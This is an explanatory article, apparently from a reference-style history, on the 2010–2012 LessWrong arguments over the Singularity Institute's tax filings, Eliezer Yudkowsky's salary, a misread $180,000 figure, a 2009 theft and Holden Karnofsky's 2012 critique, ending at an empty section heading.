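# The Dispute over Salaries at the Singularity Institute, 2010–2012

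## What did the Singularity Institute's tax filings say about pay?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American charity concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. It took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in February 2013, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. In 2011 and 2012, readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI that SIAI sponsored, argued about what the charity paid its staff. Most of the argument concerned the $95,550 that its 2009 tax return listed for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder and its best-known researcher. The figure was public because US charities have to disclose their officers' pay. For part of a day in April 2011, readers were also reacting to a false figure nearly twice as high.

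Yudkowsky founded SIAI with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. When SIAI gained charity status the following spring, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity", meaning the arrival of intelligence beyond the human level. It planned to do this by building a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve itself. The plan included safety from the start, under the name Friendly AI, and by the end of the decade safety had become central. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post from a charity evaluator whose followers kept asking about SIAI, described the mission as lowering the risks of creating AI that would far exceed human abilities.

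SIAI's income came from a few large donors and from the Singularity Summit, its annual conference. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), by the LessWrong reader Brandon Reinhart, is the fullest account of the filings written at the time. It lists $323,000 in large gifts for 2007, from the venture capitalist Peter Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). SIAI started the Summit in 2006 with Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The Summit was free until 2008, when SIAI began to charge for registration and take sponsors. It roughly broke even in 2009 and made a surplus in 2010. Reinhart judged that SIAI's assets in 2011 would not have covered a year of its spending.

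### Form 990

Form 990 is the annual return that a US charity files with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the public can read it. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an entry in ProPublica's database of charity returns, explains that a charity must file the full form if it has at least $200,000 in yearly revenue or $500,000 in assets. A charity below both limits may file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ, and one with less than $50,000 in revenue may file an electronic postcard. The limits used to be higher, and the IRS instructions for the 2010 return list the reduction among that year's changes. SIAI filed the short form for 2002 to 2004 and for 2008, and the full form for 2005 to 2007 and for 2009.

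Part VII of the full form lists a charity's officers, directors and best-paid employees, with each person's weekly hours and "reportable compensation". The compensation figure comes from the person's wage statement for the calendar year, which counts money in the year the employer paid it, regardless of when the work was done. It is pay before the employee's own taxes, and it excludes the employer's share of social security. In 2011 one commenter wrongly suggested that the listed figures might include the employer's costs, and another calculated Yudkowsky's take-home pay by assuming that only three-quarters of the $95,550 was salary, when by the form's definition all of it was.

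In Part III, a charity describes its main programs and reports how much it spent on each, including the cost of staff time. A salary listed under a person's name in Part VII can therefore also be included in a program's total in Part III, and anyone who adds the two parts together will count some money twice.

In Part VI, which covers governance, a charity reports whether independent people reviewed and approved its top officials' pay, whether they had data on comparable jobs, and whether they recorded their reasoning at the time. Federal tax law allows a charity to pay its officers no more than "reasonable compensation", which the regulations define as what similar organisations, including commercial ones, would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. The law sets no dollar ceiling, but an officer who receives more than reasonable compensation owes a penalty tax on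 the excess. If the board has taken the steps listed in Part VI, the pay is legally presumed reasonable unless the IRS rebuts that presumption. Reinhart found no indication in SIAI's returns of how it reviewed performance or adjusted salaries.

### From research grants to a salary

According to its early tax returns, SIAI paid Yudkowsky through research grants rather than a salary between 2002 and 2005. The grants were for work "of unique relevance and value to the Singularity" or to AI. Because he was also an officer, SIAI noted in the returns that no public funds had gone into the grants.

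Yudkowsky moved to a salary in 2006. Big donors first increased SIAI's income sharply that year, and total officer pay jumped too. The total then fell for several years while donations kept rising, which Reinhart took as a sign of careful management. Yudkowsky's own pay rose over the same period. In 2008 it rose 20% to $88,610, which implies roughly $73,800 in 2007. Two colleagues received about $60,000 and $37,000 in 2008. The 2009 return listed $95,550 for Yudkowsky, up 7.8%, and $52,083 for Michael Vassar, SIAI's president. Both men reported working sixty hours a week.

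SIAI took in $432,139 in gifts that year and $194,686 from the Summit. The two salaries equaled 24% of that total. Gifts alone are a better basis for comparison, because the Summit's income went mostly toward the Summit itself. The two men's combined pay equaled 34% of gifts, and Yudkowsky's equaled 22%.

SIAI staff gave another set of figures in February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran SIAI's Visiting Fellows Program, and some of Murray's colleagues. They said Yudkowsky was paid about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey around $50,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Their pay totaled about $226,000, a little under half of the roughly $500,000 SIAI was spending each year. SIAI had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel.

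Visiting fellows, who came for a few months at a time, received much less. All of them got room and board. Karnofsky's notes first list a stipend of $1,500 a month for every fellow, then only for Murray and two researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk. The stipend came to $18,000 a year. The program cost about $15,000 a month.

These figures were given as round numbers. Willey later sent the exact gross receipts for 2009, $631,794, but SIAI and GiveWell left the other figures uncorrected because they had agreed to publish the notes as rough estimates. But $80,000 is more than $15,000 below the figure on the 2009 return, a large difference to attribute to rounding.

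### The false $180,000

Gwern, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, published a case study of the Girl Scouts' finances on 24 April 2011 to show that ordinary donors could evaluate a charity. Gwern also suggested that somebody look at SIAI. Reinhart did so the next day, in *SIAI Fundraising* (2011). He had no connection with SIAI and had never given it money. He warned that these were the first charity returns he had read, called them "somewhat hairy", and asked people to check his work.

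*SIAI Fundraising* originally said that SIAI had paid Yudkowsky $83,934 "in additional compensation" for finishing the Sequences, his long series of essays on rationality. That wording survives in comments that quoted it in LessWrong's copy. Reinhart added that the money might instead have been an advance on a planned book, since the text was vague.

Reinhart explained how he made the mistake. Part VII of the 2009 return listed Yudkowsky's pay as $95,550. Line 4c of Part III listed $83,934 in expenses for a program, alongside entries for the Summit and the Visiting Fellows. In the description next to that figure, the Institute reported that Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences during the year and was now turning them into a book. Reinhart read the program's cost as a payment to Yudkowsky. Because the amount didn't match the salary in Part VII, he took it to be additional pay and added the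 two figures to get $179,484.

But line 4c was a program expense, and the obvious expense in writing essays is the writer's salary. Most or all of the $83,934 was presumably salary already reported in Part VII. Reinhart later said he would have caught this if he had totalled the program section, because that total is not carried into the return's main accounts.

Before the correction, some readers were dismayed. One past donor called the payment "pretty shocking and the worst thing I've ever learned about SIAI". Another commenter, who thought $95,550 a little high, called $180,000 "ludicrous" and calculated that each extra dollar donated would add 28 cents to the pay of a man already earning that much. The 28 cents comes from dividing the false total by SIAI's income for the year. Someone pointed out in reply that the calculation also depends on SIAI dividing new money in the same proportions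 as old, which is unlikely, but agreed that $180,000 would have been unreasonable if true.

Yudkowsky replied in the thread that this had not happened. He said he had received only his standard salary in 2009, and guessed that someone had entered it on the form as the cost of the Sequences. Reinhart corrected the post the day he published it, explained his mistake and apologised. "No apology is required; you wrote without malice," Yudkowsky replied. The shocked donor marked the comment as a false alarm. A reader who had found the figure unsurprising, having always assumed that SIAI paid high salaries, donated $10 as a penance.

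In a separate LessWrong thread, another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky had probably received much of the $83,934 on top of his salary. Yudkowsky was still rebutting this idea in 2013.

Reinhart's revised analysis, posted by 2 May, left out the bonus. He had expected Yudkowsky to earn about $70,000, and the real figure was slightly higher. He concluded that SIAI's finances were sound and that he ought to donate, and he told readers that he could not keep this opinion out of his account. He suggested, among other things, that SIAI itemise its program expenses in more detail, which would have made his own error much harder to make.

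### Thirteen months' pay in one year

Even without the bonus, Yudkowsky thought that $95,550 was too high for his year's salary. He thought $84,000 sounded right, perhaps because he had just been looking at the $83,934. He recalled that the firm handling SIAI's payroll had mistakenly counted his January 2010 pay in the 2009 tax year. For the revised analysis, he named the firm as Paychex and said that his actual salary had been constant, or roughly so, from 2008 to 2010. By his later account, the money went out on 31 December instead of 1 January. Reportable compensation is counted by date of payment, so paying him a day early would move a month's pay from the 2010 return to the 2009 return.

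If $95,550 covered thirteen months, Yudkowsky earned $7,350 a month, or $88,200 a year. SIAI's return for 2008 listed $88,610, which is less than half of one per cent higher, so a flat salary from 2008 to 2009 fits the returns very well. One extra month adds 8.3% to a year's pay, close to the 7.8% rise Reinhart had measured.

The figure of $95,550 also divides by thirteen into a whole number of dollars. One in thirteen whole-dollar figures does, so this deserves little weight. Vassar's $52,083 does not divide evenly, but his pay may have changed during the year, and Yudkowsky was speaking only of his own salary.

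A 7.8% raise would have produced the same figure on the 2009 return, but the interview of February 2011, in which SIAI put Yudkowsky's pay at about $80,000, is evidence against one. He would have had to take a large cut soon after the raise, and nobody mentioned a cut. Someone who joined SIAI's staff shortly afterwards also confirmed the payroll error, based on conversations with Willey. This testimony comes from insiders, and some of it was recalled years later, but it agrees with the arithmetic.

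The 2010 return offers a better check, as Reinhart saw at the time. If SIAI had paid January 2010's salary in December 2009, the 2010 total should cover only eleven months' pay, or about $80,850, provided that the payroll firm did not make the same mistake at the end of 2010. The $80,000 that SIAI quoted to Karnofsky is close to this figure. Whoever supplied it may have had the 2010 wage total in mind, or may have rounded down.

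ProPublica gives $201,200 as the total pay of SIAI's officers and key employees in 2010. It doesn't break this down by person, so the total can't show whether Yudkowsky received eleven or twelve months' salary, a difference of only $7,350. The four salaries quoted in February 2011 add up to almost $25,000 more than that total, so some of those people must have earned less during 2010 or not been counted as officers or key employees.

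In a note dated 13 December 2011 at the head of his revised analysis, Reinhart promised to add the 2010 data within the week, but the text below it still describes the 2010 return as forthcoming. The $80,850 figure therefore remains an unconfirmed prediction. MIRI lists that return on its website, and the entry for Yudkowsky in Part VII would show whether the prediction was right.

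## Was Eliezer Yudkowsky's salary too high?

Without the false bonus and the extra month's pay, Yudkowsky's salary came to about $88,200. Some LessWrong readers still thought this was too much for a small charity to pay, while others thought it was low for someone who could have been writing software. They argued about it in the comments under Reinhart's two posts, sometimes long after he published them. The tax returns could settle very little of this, because they don't show which job Yudkowsky's should be compared with or how much his work was worth.

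### Which job to compare it with

In his revised analysis, *SIAI*, Reinhart thought it reasonable to compare Yudkowsky with professional software developers and wrote that Yudkowsky could make "a fair amount more" in private industry. Reinhart gave no figures for developers' wages. His original guess of $70,000 was what he thought a programmer would earn, less a discount for working at a charity.

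Some readers doubted that Yudkowsky could earn a developer's wage. One had seen no sign that his coding was especially advanced, and noted that SIAI was now recruiting for breadth of mathematical experience rather than coding skill. Someone replied that his salary should be compared with what he would be earning if he had worked as a programmer for as long as SIAI had existed. Another reader, speaking from experience, said that a hedge fund or a bank would easily pay him $95,000 if he knew some mathematics, probably even without a degree.

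Yudkowsky himself had named programming as a likely alternative career. In November 2009 LessWrong's readers submitted questions for him and voted on them. He filmed his answers to the most popular ones on 11 December, and the forum published them as *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He said that if he could contribute nothing to Friendly AI, he would probably promote human rationality, and if that were impossible too, he would probably be a programmer who wrote science fiction as a hobby. A developer's wage is therefore a reasonable guide to what he gave up by working for SIAI.

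Software developers' pay is a poor benchmark for the work SIAI was paying Yudkowsky to do, such as writing the Sequences. A reader of *SIAI Fundraising*, Reinhart's first draft, suggested comparing him with philosophers, writers, teachers and fundraisers, which fits that work much better and is closer to the legal test of reasonable compensation. Writers and teachers generally earn less than software developers, so the salary looks higher on this comparison. But the reader gave no wages, and without them nobody could tell whether $88,200 was slightly or greatly above the usual rate.

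A closer comparison is Anna Salamon, who was also a research fellow at SIAI. According to figures SIAI gave GiveWell (2011), she earned less than half as much as Yudkowsky. He was much better known and had been there from the start. One reader compared firing him to Nirvana firing its singer, Kurt Cobain, because most of the money and public attention would go with him. If that was true, SIAI had a good reason to pay him more than its other researchers, though that reason is unrelated to what programmers earn.

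Vassar's pay of $52,083 drew the opposite complaint. One reader said that Vassar wasn't paying himself enough, and that the sum was not much in New York or San Francisco, "Or North Dakota, for that matter." Someone replied that the low pay was a symptom of SIAI's shortage of money, unless some other program was getting too much.

The gap between Vassar's and Yudkowsky's hourly pay depends partly on how many hours Vassar worked, and accounts of this conflict. Reinhart's draft said that both men reported sixty hours a week, but a commenter on the revised version, citing the same 2009 return, gave Vassar's hours as forty. Vassar earned about $17 an hour if he worked sixty hours a week, or $25 if he worked forty, compared with $28 for Yudkowsky. Another reader inferred that Vassar worked more than forty hours, because the two couldn't talk on the phone for ten minutes without Vassar getting another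 call.

### Half-time in industry

One reader of *SIAI Fundraising* disliked the comparison with programmers because nobody had tested it. The reader proposed that SIAI put Yudkowsky, and possibly Vassar, on half time and half pay. They would spend the rest of their working week in jobs unconnected with SIAI, which would exercise their skills on short-term tasks and show roughly what another employer would pay them.

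The commenter STL objected that hard problems need concentrated thought, and that people think badly when they have to split their attention. The proposer answered that a person can alternate whole days between two jobs, and that SIAI would have about $40,000 in saved salary to make up for any lost work. In another LessWrong exchange, someone asked Yudkowsky what he gained compared with supporting himself through an easy day job. He replied that he could not work two jobs and do justice to either.

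A longer reply to the proposal made the better objection that the test would measure the wrong skill. SIAI was not employing Yudkowsky as an ordinary programmer. If it wanted him to write AI software, half a week at a random software company would show little about how well he could do that. If it wanted him to think about rationality and machine ethics, the relevant market was the one for philosophers. Even that market would put little value on reducing existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future), which SIAI saw as the point of his work.

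The same commenter imagined a bored chief executive of a large company, used to earning millions, who becomes interested in AI and agrees to replace Yudkowsky for half of Yudkowsky's salary. SIAI would then employ someone with an enormous market value, but it would be absurd to tell donors that this was a great stride towards safe AI. It is hard to see an answer to this, and the proposer didn't give one. Yudkowsky could have turned out to be a mediocre programmer and an excellent researcher, or the reverse.

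Beyond programming, the proposer worried that people inside an organisation can build comfortable positions for themselves and argue that they deserve good pay, even if they produce little. The proposer thought SIAI was asking for unconditional donations in return for infrequent reports, and that a charity funded this way could end up existing mainly to sustain itself. The proposer also suggested that outside auditors regularly compare salaries with industry standards. This is a much more ordinary idea than the half-time jobs, and close to one of the governance questions on Form 990.

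The person who proposed the thought experiment agreed it was bad that SIAI couldn't easily document its progress. Yudkowsky's filmed answers partly support this worry. He said most of the real progress on Friendly AI had been on things he would "rather not talk about". The main exception was timeless decision theory, his account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices. A member of a decision-theory group that had formed around LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky liked secrecy "way too much", and said the group had moved on without his guidance but missed his input. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had since become more open, because he was writing up the theory for the public.

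Others thought that SIAI's dependence on a few large donors was enough protection. One reader argued that if those donors decided Yudkowsky wasn't worth the money, he would be gone very quickly, and that until then it was their money to spend. This argument was plausible for the largest donors. According to a comment under Reinhart's revised analysis, three major recent donors sat on the board alongside Vassar and Yudkowsky, so they could ask about unpublished work and vote on the budget. Someone who gave $100 could do neither, and could only read what Yudkowsky had published and look up his salary.

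Another commenter asked why the board shouldn't simply employ the two men full time and keep evaluating their work, as any other organisation would. This seems the obvious answer, but SIAI would have reassured more people by explaining how the board evaluated that work.

### "Critical path"

Yudkowsky defended his pay in a comment under *SIAI*, where readers had been discussing how little SIAI could get away with paying him. One said that SIAI paid him more than he needed to live on so that he would feel secure and happy in his job, and that paying him more than $50,000 would make no sense if the extra money were of no use to him. Another replied that his salary also depended on what he could earn elsewhere and who SIAI could get instead, and someone then remarked that it must be weird for Yudkowsky to read the discussion.

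Yudkowsky replied that he was on the "critical path for our organizational mission", a project-management term for the tasks that determine how soon a project can finish. If SIAI paid him less, he said, he would have to spend time and energy getting by on a smaller income. Assuming all went well, "future intergalactic civilizations would look back and think this was incredibly stupid". He said the board at least tried to avoid such decisions.

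Leaving aside the claims about intergalactic civilizations, this is an ordinary argument about productivity. Suppose SIAI had cut Yudkowsky's salary by $10,000, and an hour of his work was worth exactly what SIAI paid for it. If he worked sixty hours a week, the cut would have been a mistake only if it reduced his work by more than about seven hours a week, which is a lot. If his work was worth five times his pay, losing an hour and a half a week would have been enough.

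This defence can't persuade a donor who doubts that Yudkowsky's work is valuable. It is a convincing reason to pay a key researcher enough that he doesn't have to take on other work or worry about rent, but it gives much less guidance on whether to pay him $88,000 or $78,000. Nobody outside SIAI knew how that difference would affect his output, and he may not have known either.

STL also argued that returning $10,000 a year would affect Yudkowsky much more than SIAI. The sum was 11% of his salary and about 2% of SIAI's annual spending. But SIAI was small enough for such amounts to matter. If it had paid Yudkowsky what it paid Vassar in 2009, it would have saved about $36,000, equal to Salamon's entire salary.

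One reader estimated that Yudkowsky's pay came to about $50,000 after tax. The reader's own frugal household spent $35,000 a year in a cheaper city, and the reader attributed the difference to higher rent in the Bay Area. But the estimate wrongly treated a quarter of Yudkowsky's pay as employer's costs. At the same tax rates, a salary of $88,200 leaves nearly $60,000, and higher rent does not explain all of the difference between that and $35,000.

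### Asking others to give

V_V, another LessWrong commenter, thought the salary was inconsistent with what Yudkowsky asked of other people. Yudkowsky believed that SIAI's work might decide whether humanity survived, and he urged others to give it a substantial part of their income. V_V argued that Yudkowsky could give to it himself by accepting a lower salary, and that SIAI could use the money to hire more staff and do more research. V_V thought he seemed unwilling to make any sacrifice for his stated beliefs, but was not suggesting that he live on a subsistence wage.

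This criticism came well after the original discussion. V_V drew on the fifth of Yudkowsky's filmed answers, and a reader's transcript of *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* appeared only on 14 November 2011, more than six months after Reinhart's draft. Another commenter accused V_V of using a deceptively edited quotation and pointed to the full answer. V_V replied that someone else had edited it and that the editing didn't seem particularly deceptive.

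Yudkowsky's full answer weakens the charge. He said that a person who faced the situation rationally couldn't justify trading away any part of humanity's future for present enjoyment. But he added that very few people can live like that, and "I'm not one of them myself". He also advised donors against extreme sacrifice, giving the example of a banker who earns $500,000, lives on $50,000 and gives away the rest. He thought the banker would probably do more good by keeping $100,000, because other people would be more likely to follow an example that looked bearable. V_V read this as a special exemption for Wall Street.

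The figures were only illustrative, but Yudkowsky applied the same principle to himself. He asked people to give what they could sustain, and he was living on less than he would have let the banker keep. V_V also overstated Yudkowsky's position by claiming he thought any single extra dollar could make the difference between a wonderful future and extinction. In the filmed answer, Yudkowsky argued that SIAI could make better use of extra money than most causes, and he warned that pouring billions of dollars into Friendly AI would probably do harm.

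That answers the accusation of hypocrisy, but V_V was right that a pay cut was the most direct way for Yudkowsky to give. Someone made a similar argument under *SIAI*, in reply to a reader who had wondered how much Yudkowsky donated to charity. They wrote that the rational way for him to give was to lower his salary until any further cut would make him less effective, and that he claimed to be doing this. The reader accepted this and said that the interesting question was what that salary was. For Yudkowsky it seemed to be about $100,000. Only he could judge whether that was the right figure, and he had an obvious interest in the answer.

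A small donor also asked about Yudkowsky's household spending. Yudkowsky had already said that his salary roughly matched his expenses in an expensive area. He replied that the money was his to spend and that he would not take more such questions. His refusal was reasonable, since donors can judge whether a charity pays too much without knowing what its employees buy.

### Leaving the Bay Area

Reinhart suggested that SIAI "consider relocating to a cheaper part of the planet". He expected that research fellows would have to work for less than the market rate, or for nothing, and would be better off where the money went further. Somebody else proposed Thailand, not entirely seriously. The reply was that staff needed to meet collaborators, donors, board members and journalists in the United States, and that flights and jet lag would outweigh the savings.

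V_V raised the subject again in the later exchange, and Gwern argued for staying in the Bay Area, saying it was the centre of the technology world and had more potential donors, critics and recruits than anywhere else. Gwern's main example was the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which had moved from Florida to San Francisco a few years earlier. Gwern had disliked the expense at the time, but multimillion-dollar gifts and grants began arriving within a year or two.

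V_V pointed out that SIAI mostly produced philosophical writing, that few of its staff were computer scientists, and that most of its money came from a handful of people. V_V argued that Peter Thiel, the largest donor, could use the internet or get on a plane. V_V also said that Facebook had been based in Massachusetts until 2011, but it had moved to Palo Alto in 2004. Gwern thought that SIAI would never have won Thiel's support if it had stayed in Atlanta, and would lose it by leaving California.

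Neither of them knew what Thiel would do, but he had given $250,000 in the year before the GiveWell interview, more than the combined salaries of the four full-time employees. If moving had let SIAI cut those salaries by a third, it would have saved about $75,000 a year. On those figures alone, the move would have lost money if it made Thiel more than 30 percentage points likelier to stop giving.

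That is a large increase in risk, and Gwern's argument depends more on the donors and staff SIAI had yet to find. The Wikimedia example is only weak evidence for it, since Wikipedia was one of the most visited websites in the world and might have attracted large gifts wherever it was based. Still, SIAI was trying to grow, and Gwern had a good case that moving away to save on salaries would be "penny-wise and pound-foolish". V_V's fallback was that Yudkowsky could stay in the Bay Area and accept a lower salary. Gwern didn't dispute this, but said it wasn't the point at issue.

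### Reinhart's decision

Reinhart began his research after pledging enough money to send one person to SIAI's rationality "mini-boot camp", and he finished it intending to give more. Yudkowsky's pay had little to do with the decision. Reinhart was impressed by the publicity that the Summit brought and by SIAI's overall restraint on officer pay. He admitted he didn't know how high a salary would have put him off. His concern about pay was that SIAI would need to recruit more research fellows in the future and good ones would be expensive, so he wanted it to build up savings.

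He also asked how donors would verify the value of SIAI's core research in the coming years, much the same worry behind the half-time proposal. He suggested that SIAI occasionally tell its supporters what Yudkowsky and the other research fellows were working on.

Several readers said that seeing the accounts laid out had made them more likely to donate. One wanted more analysis of whether the money did any good. Another thanked Reinhart for a very helpful overview and said only that they had come to a different conclusion.

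## Did pay matter in the 2012 criticism of the Institute?

A year after Reinhart's analysis, SIAI faced a much broader criticism, which did not include salaries. On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) told LessWrong's readers in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the charity. Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, read a draft and agreed that the complaints about SIAI's past competence were generally correct. Pay came up only in the comments, where readers used it to support one of Karnofsky's points.

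### Karnofsky's complaints

Karnofsky had three objections to SIAI's views on AI. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if SIAI built an all-powerful AI with a carefully checked "Friendly" goal, because its designers would be relying entirely on a theory they had never tested. He thought a "tool" AI that only displays its plans, as Google Maps displays a route, would be much safer than an AI that carries them out, and that SIAI had neglected this distinction. And he thought SIAI's picture of the future depended on so many specific events that its idea of Friendliness would very probably be irrelevant.

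His view of the organisation followed partly from these objections. He had read a very large share of what SIAI had published and found no clear answer to any of the three. Since SIAI was trying to raise awareness of AI risk, he took its weak arguments as a sign of weak general competence. He also thought that claims this important, if argued well, should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he knew of no public statement in which either agreed with SIAI's specific views. He suspected from their talks at the Summit that both disagreed.

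Karnofsky also complained that SIAI avoided feedback. He wanted it to attempt things that outsiders would recognise as achievements, such as inventions with commercial value. He welcomed its new strategic plan and monthly updates, but the goals he found in them were all either very basic, like a new website, or very vague, like publishing more papers. Donors had the same problem in 2011, when they tried to work out whether Yudkowsky's research was worth his salary.

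Karnofsky also saw no good evidence that SIAI's staff and supporters were as rational as they seemed to believe. He had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but he compared them to pleasant essays on what makes a good basketball player, which would not show that the author could play. Successful businesses, prestigious awards or accumulated wealth would have impressed him more.

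Finally, Karnofsky thought that SIAI's activities had little to do with its goals. Its core staff seemed to put more effort into LessWrong posts and rationality training than into the theory of safe AI, and Yudkowsky seemed busy with popular books. Karnofsky never argued that the staff's time cost too much, but this criticism comes closest to a complaint about pay, because a charity that spends nearly half its money on four salaries is mostly buying those people's time.

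He can't have overlooked the salaries. He had conducted the GiveWell interview in which SIAI disclosed them, and the figure he gave for the theft matches the one on the 2009 return, which also listed Yudkowsky's pay. He did think SIAI had more money than it should, and that withholding donations would probably help its mission more than giving. A smaller budget might well have meant lower pay or fewer staff, but he left that choice to SIAI.

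### The theft

Karnofsky's one financial complaint was that SIAI had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, or 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. The loss was more than sixteen months of Yudkowsky's salary at the corrected rate. Cutting his pay by $10,000 a year, as some readers had discussed, would have taken almost twelve years to save as much. Karnofsky blamed a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both, and wanted a clear public statement of what had happened.

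Little about the theft was public. A local crime report, which a reader found and quoted under *SIAI Fundraising*, described an arrest on 10 December on charges of embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy, and put SIAI's loss at $51,000. On its return for 2009, SIAI reported more than twice that sum as "Misappropriation of assets, by a contractor" and said it had sued to recover the money. The reader inferred that SIAI had found more losses after the arrest, which seems likely. Reinhart thought the theft had wiped out the year's surplus.

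Vassar had emailed supporters about the theft in December 2009. According to one recipient, he wrote that this person had taken advantage of SIAI's trust and that the pending legal action limited what he could say, but he invited further questions. In 2011 a commenter who knew something of the case said that it was still before a criminal court and that SIAI had not recovered most of the money. The commenter understood that only this contractor had the necessary access to SIAI's accounts, and that the controls on it had obviously been inadequate.

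One reader asked SIAI to post the police report and the contractor's contract, and worried that it was keeping quiet out of embarrassment. Someone else asked why a charity devoted to one kind of risk should be embarrassed to fall victim to another. The first reader replied that SIAI promoted a way of thinking that was supposed to help with everyday goals too, and that losing over $100,000 probably meant a failure of thinking. Karnofsky's complaint about rationality was similar. But a single theft is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Charities lose money this way often enough that Form 990 has since 2008 required them to report any "significant diversion" of assets, according to KQED's *Local Nonprofits on List of Organizations Hit by Theft, Fraud*. The article counted nearly 50 Bay Area nonprofits with misappropriated funds.

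In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser conceded that SIAI had monitored its funds so little that someone could take $118,000 before it noticed. He also gave the first news of the case in some time, reporting that SIAI had won stipulated judgments (court judgments on terms both sides accept) for much of the money and had upcoming court dates to seek the rest. The judgments entitled SIAI to collect the money, but he didn't say how much it had collected.

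He dated the theft to 2010, which must be a mistake, because Vassar's email went out in December 2009 and SIAI reported the loss on its return for that year. One reader of *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, a separate thread for the organisational complaints, concluded from Muehlhauser's comment that the criminal case had failed. That doesn't follow, because a victim can win a civil judgment whatever happens in a criminal court.

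### How salaries came up

Muehlhauser mentioned the theft in a long list of recent management reforms. Most were so basic that readers began to ask why SIAI hadn't made them years before. Muehlhauser asked whether SIAI's people were really more rational than others or had only learned to avoid a few particular biases. One commenter answered that a highly rational group would have spotted such easy improvements, and asked why SIAI had raised salaries instead of spending the money on them. The commenter mentioned Yudkowsky's $80,000 and compared SIAI to a homeless person who is trying to save for an apartment but keeps eating in restaurants.

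Muehlhauser replied that he believed everyone except Yudkowsky earned between $42,000 and $48,000, which was low for the Bay Area. By his account, the lowest salaries had risen from the $36,000 that Salamon earned in early 2011, and nobody but Yudkowsky still earned as much as Willey and Vassar had then. The commenter, who had imagined something worse, called the range "at least reasonable".

One of SIAI's ten largest donors remarked that Yudkowsky earned more than he did, but said he didn't mind. Others compared the staff with new graduates. One thought the pay was very good for someone just out of college without a degree, and another replied that many graduates they knew were starting on $60,000 to $80,000.

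Another reader accepted that SIAI's pay was low by Bay Area standards but wondered whether it was low for the cost of living there. This reader lived elsewhere and drew up a monthly budget from prices found online. The budget survives in the copy of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong. A salary of $48,000 left about $3,000 a month after tax. A one-bedroom apartment in or near Berkeley cost $1,500, and food cost $600 for someone who ate out most days. The remaining $900 seemed comfortable for a young person without dependents. The reader said this was not an argument for cutting anyone's pay.

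The budget used the top of the range. At the same tax rate, someone on $42,000 would have had about $525 left each month, and someone on $36,000 only $150. But Muehlhauser said most of the staff rented single rooms, which would have cost less than the apartment in the budget. A single person could probably have managed on $36,000 with some care, as SIAI's staff had recently been doing.

### More people or better-paid people

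Muehlhauser's main defence was that lower salaries would save money but SIAI would get less done. A commenter called Steven pointed out that this wasn't obvious. He thought salaries had once been about 40% of their current level, so SIAI could have hired 2.5 times as many people for the same money, though he granted that the extra recruits would be less able.

Muehlhauser doubted the 40%, and said most people were earning $36,000 when he joined. Another commenter, Will, recalled that Salamon and the researcher Steve Rayhawk had both earned around $20,000 at some point. Muehlhauser suspected they had been living on savings or had found cheap housing. He was probably right about Rayhawk, who had received the fellows program's $18,000 stipend, with free room and board. The stipend is exactly 40% of $45,000, the middle of the 2012 range, but that comparison leaves out what SIAI spent on housing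 and feeding him. The $36,000 figure is the better starting point for ordinary salaries.

This makes the trade-off much smaller than Steven suggested. Three people on $48,000 cost as much as four on $36,000, so each of the three has to do a third more work to match the larger team. If the fourth person is only half as productive as the others, each of the three has to do only a sixth more. New staff also need managing, which makes the larger team even less attractive.

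Muehlhauser tried to show that better pay bought more work. He said he was working sixty hours a week, and that on a lower salary he could not have afforded a taxi to an appointment that week and would have spent an hour and a half each way on buses. He thought future civilizations would find such a choice "profoundly stupid", much as Yudkowsky had when defending his own salary. But saving at most three hours on one journey is far from enough to produce a third more work. Achieving that through longer hours alone would require a person who would have worked 45 hours a week on $36,000 to work 60 on $48,000. The extra pay would have to save fifteen hours every week, the equivalent of at least five such journeys.

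Will objected that Muehlhauser had mostly repeated his conclusion without comparing the drawbacks of lower pay with what SIAI could have done with the money saved. He also thought Muehlhauser should be especially careful about sounding so certain when his own salary was at stake. Still, Will found it quite plausible that $40,000 to $50,000 was the best level. Steven largely agreed with Will but left the discussion because the subject seemed too personal for a detailed argument to be useful.

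Muehlhauser made a different argument. He said he couldn't really get by on less, so a pay cut would make him leave. He calculated that at $48,000 a year for sixty hours a week he cost SIAI $15.38 an hour, and he thought it would struggle to find anything else as valuable at that price. The arithmetic is right, and the rate looks low for an executive director. If he really would have left, SIAI had to compare him with whoever would replace him, and a few lost hours no longer mattered much. But donors couldn't infer from his argument what his colleagues would accept, and a remark in another LessWrong thread complicates it even for him. When a reader there criticised a job offer as plainly below the market rate, someone replying on SIAI's behalf listed Muehlhauser among the skilled people willing to work for such money.

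One critic told Muehlhauser, "It is called a budget, son," and said that plenty of people worked harder for less. Somebody replied that SIAI evidently needed an emotionless robot with no interest in its own standard of living. Another reader asked whether even higher salaries might raise productivity further. That question follows from Muehlhauser's reasoning, which includes no point at which raises should stop.

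### What recruits will accept

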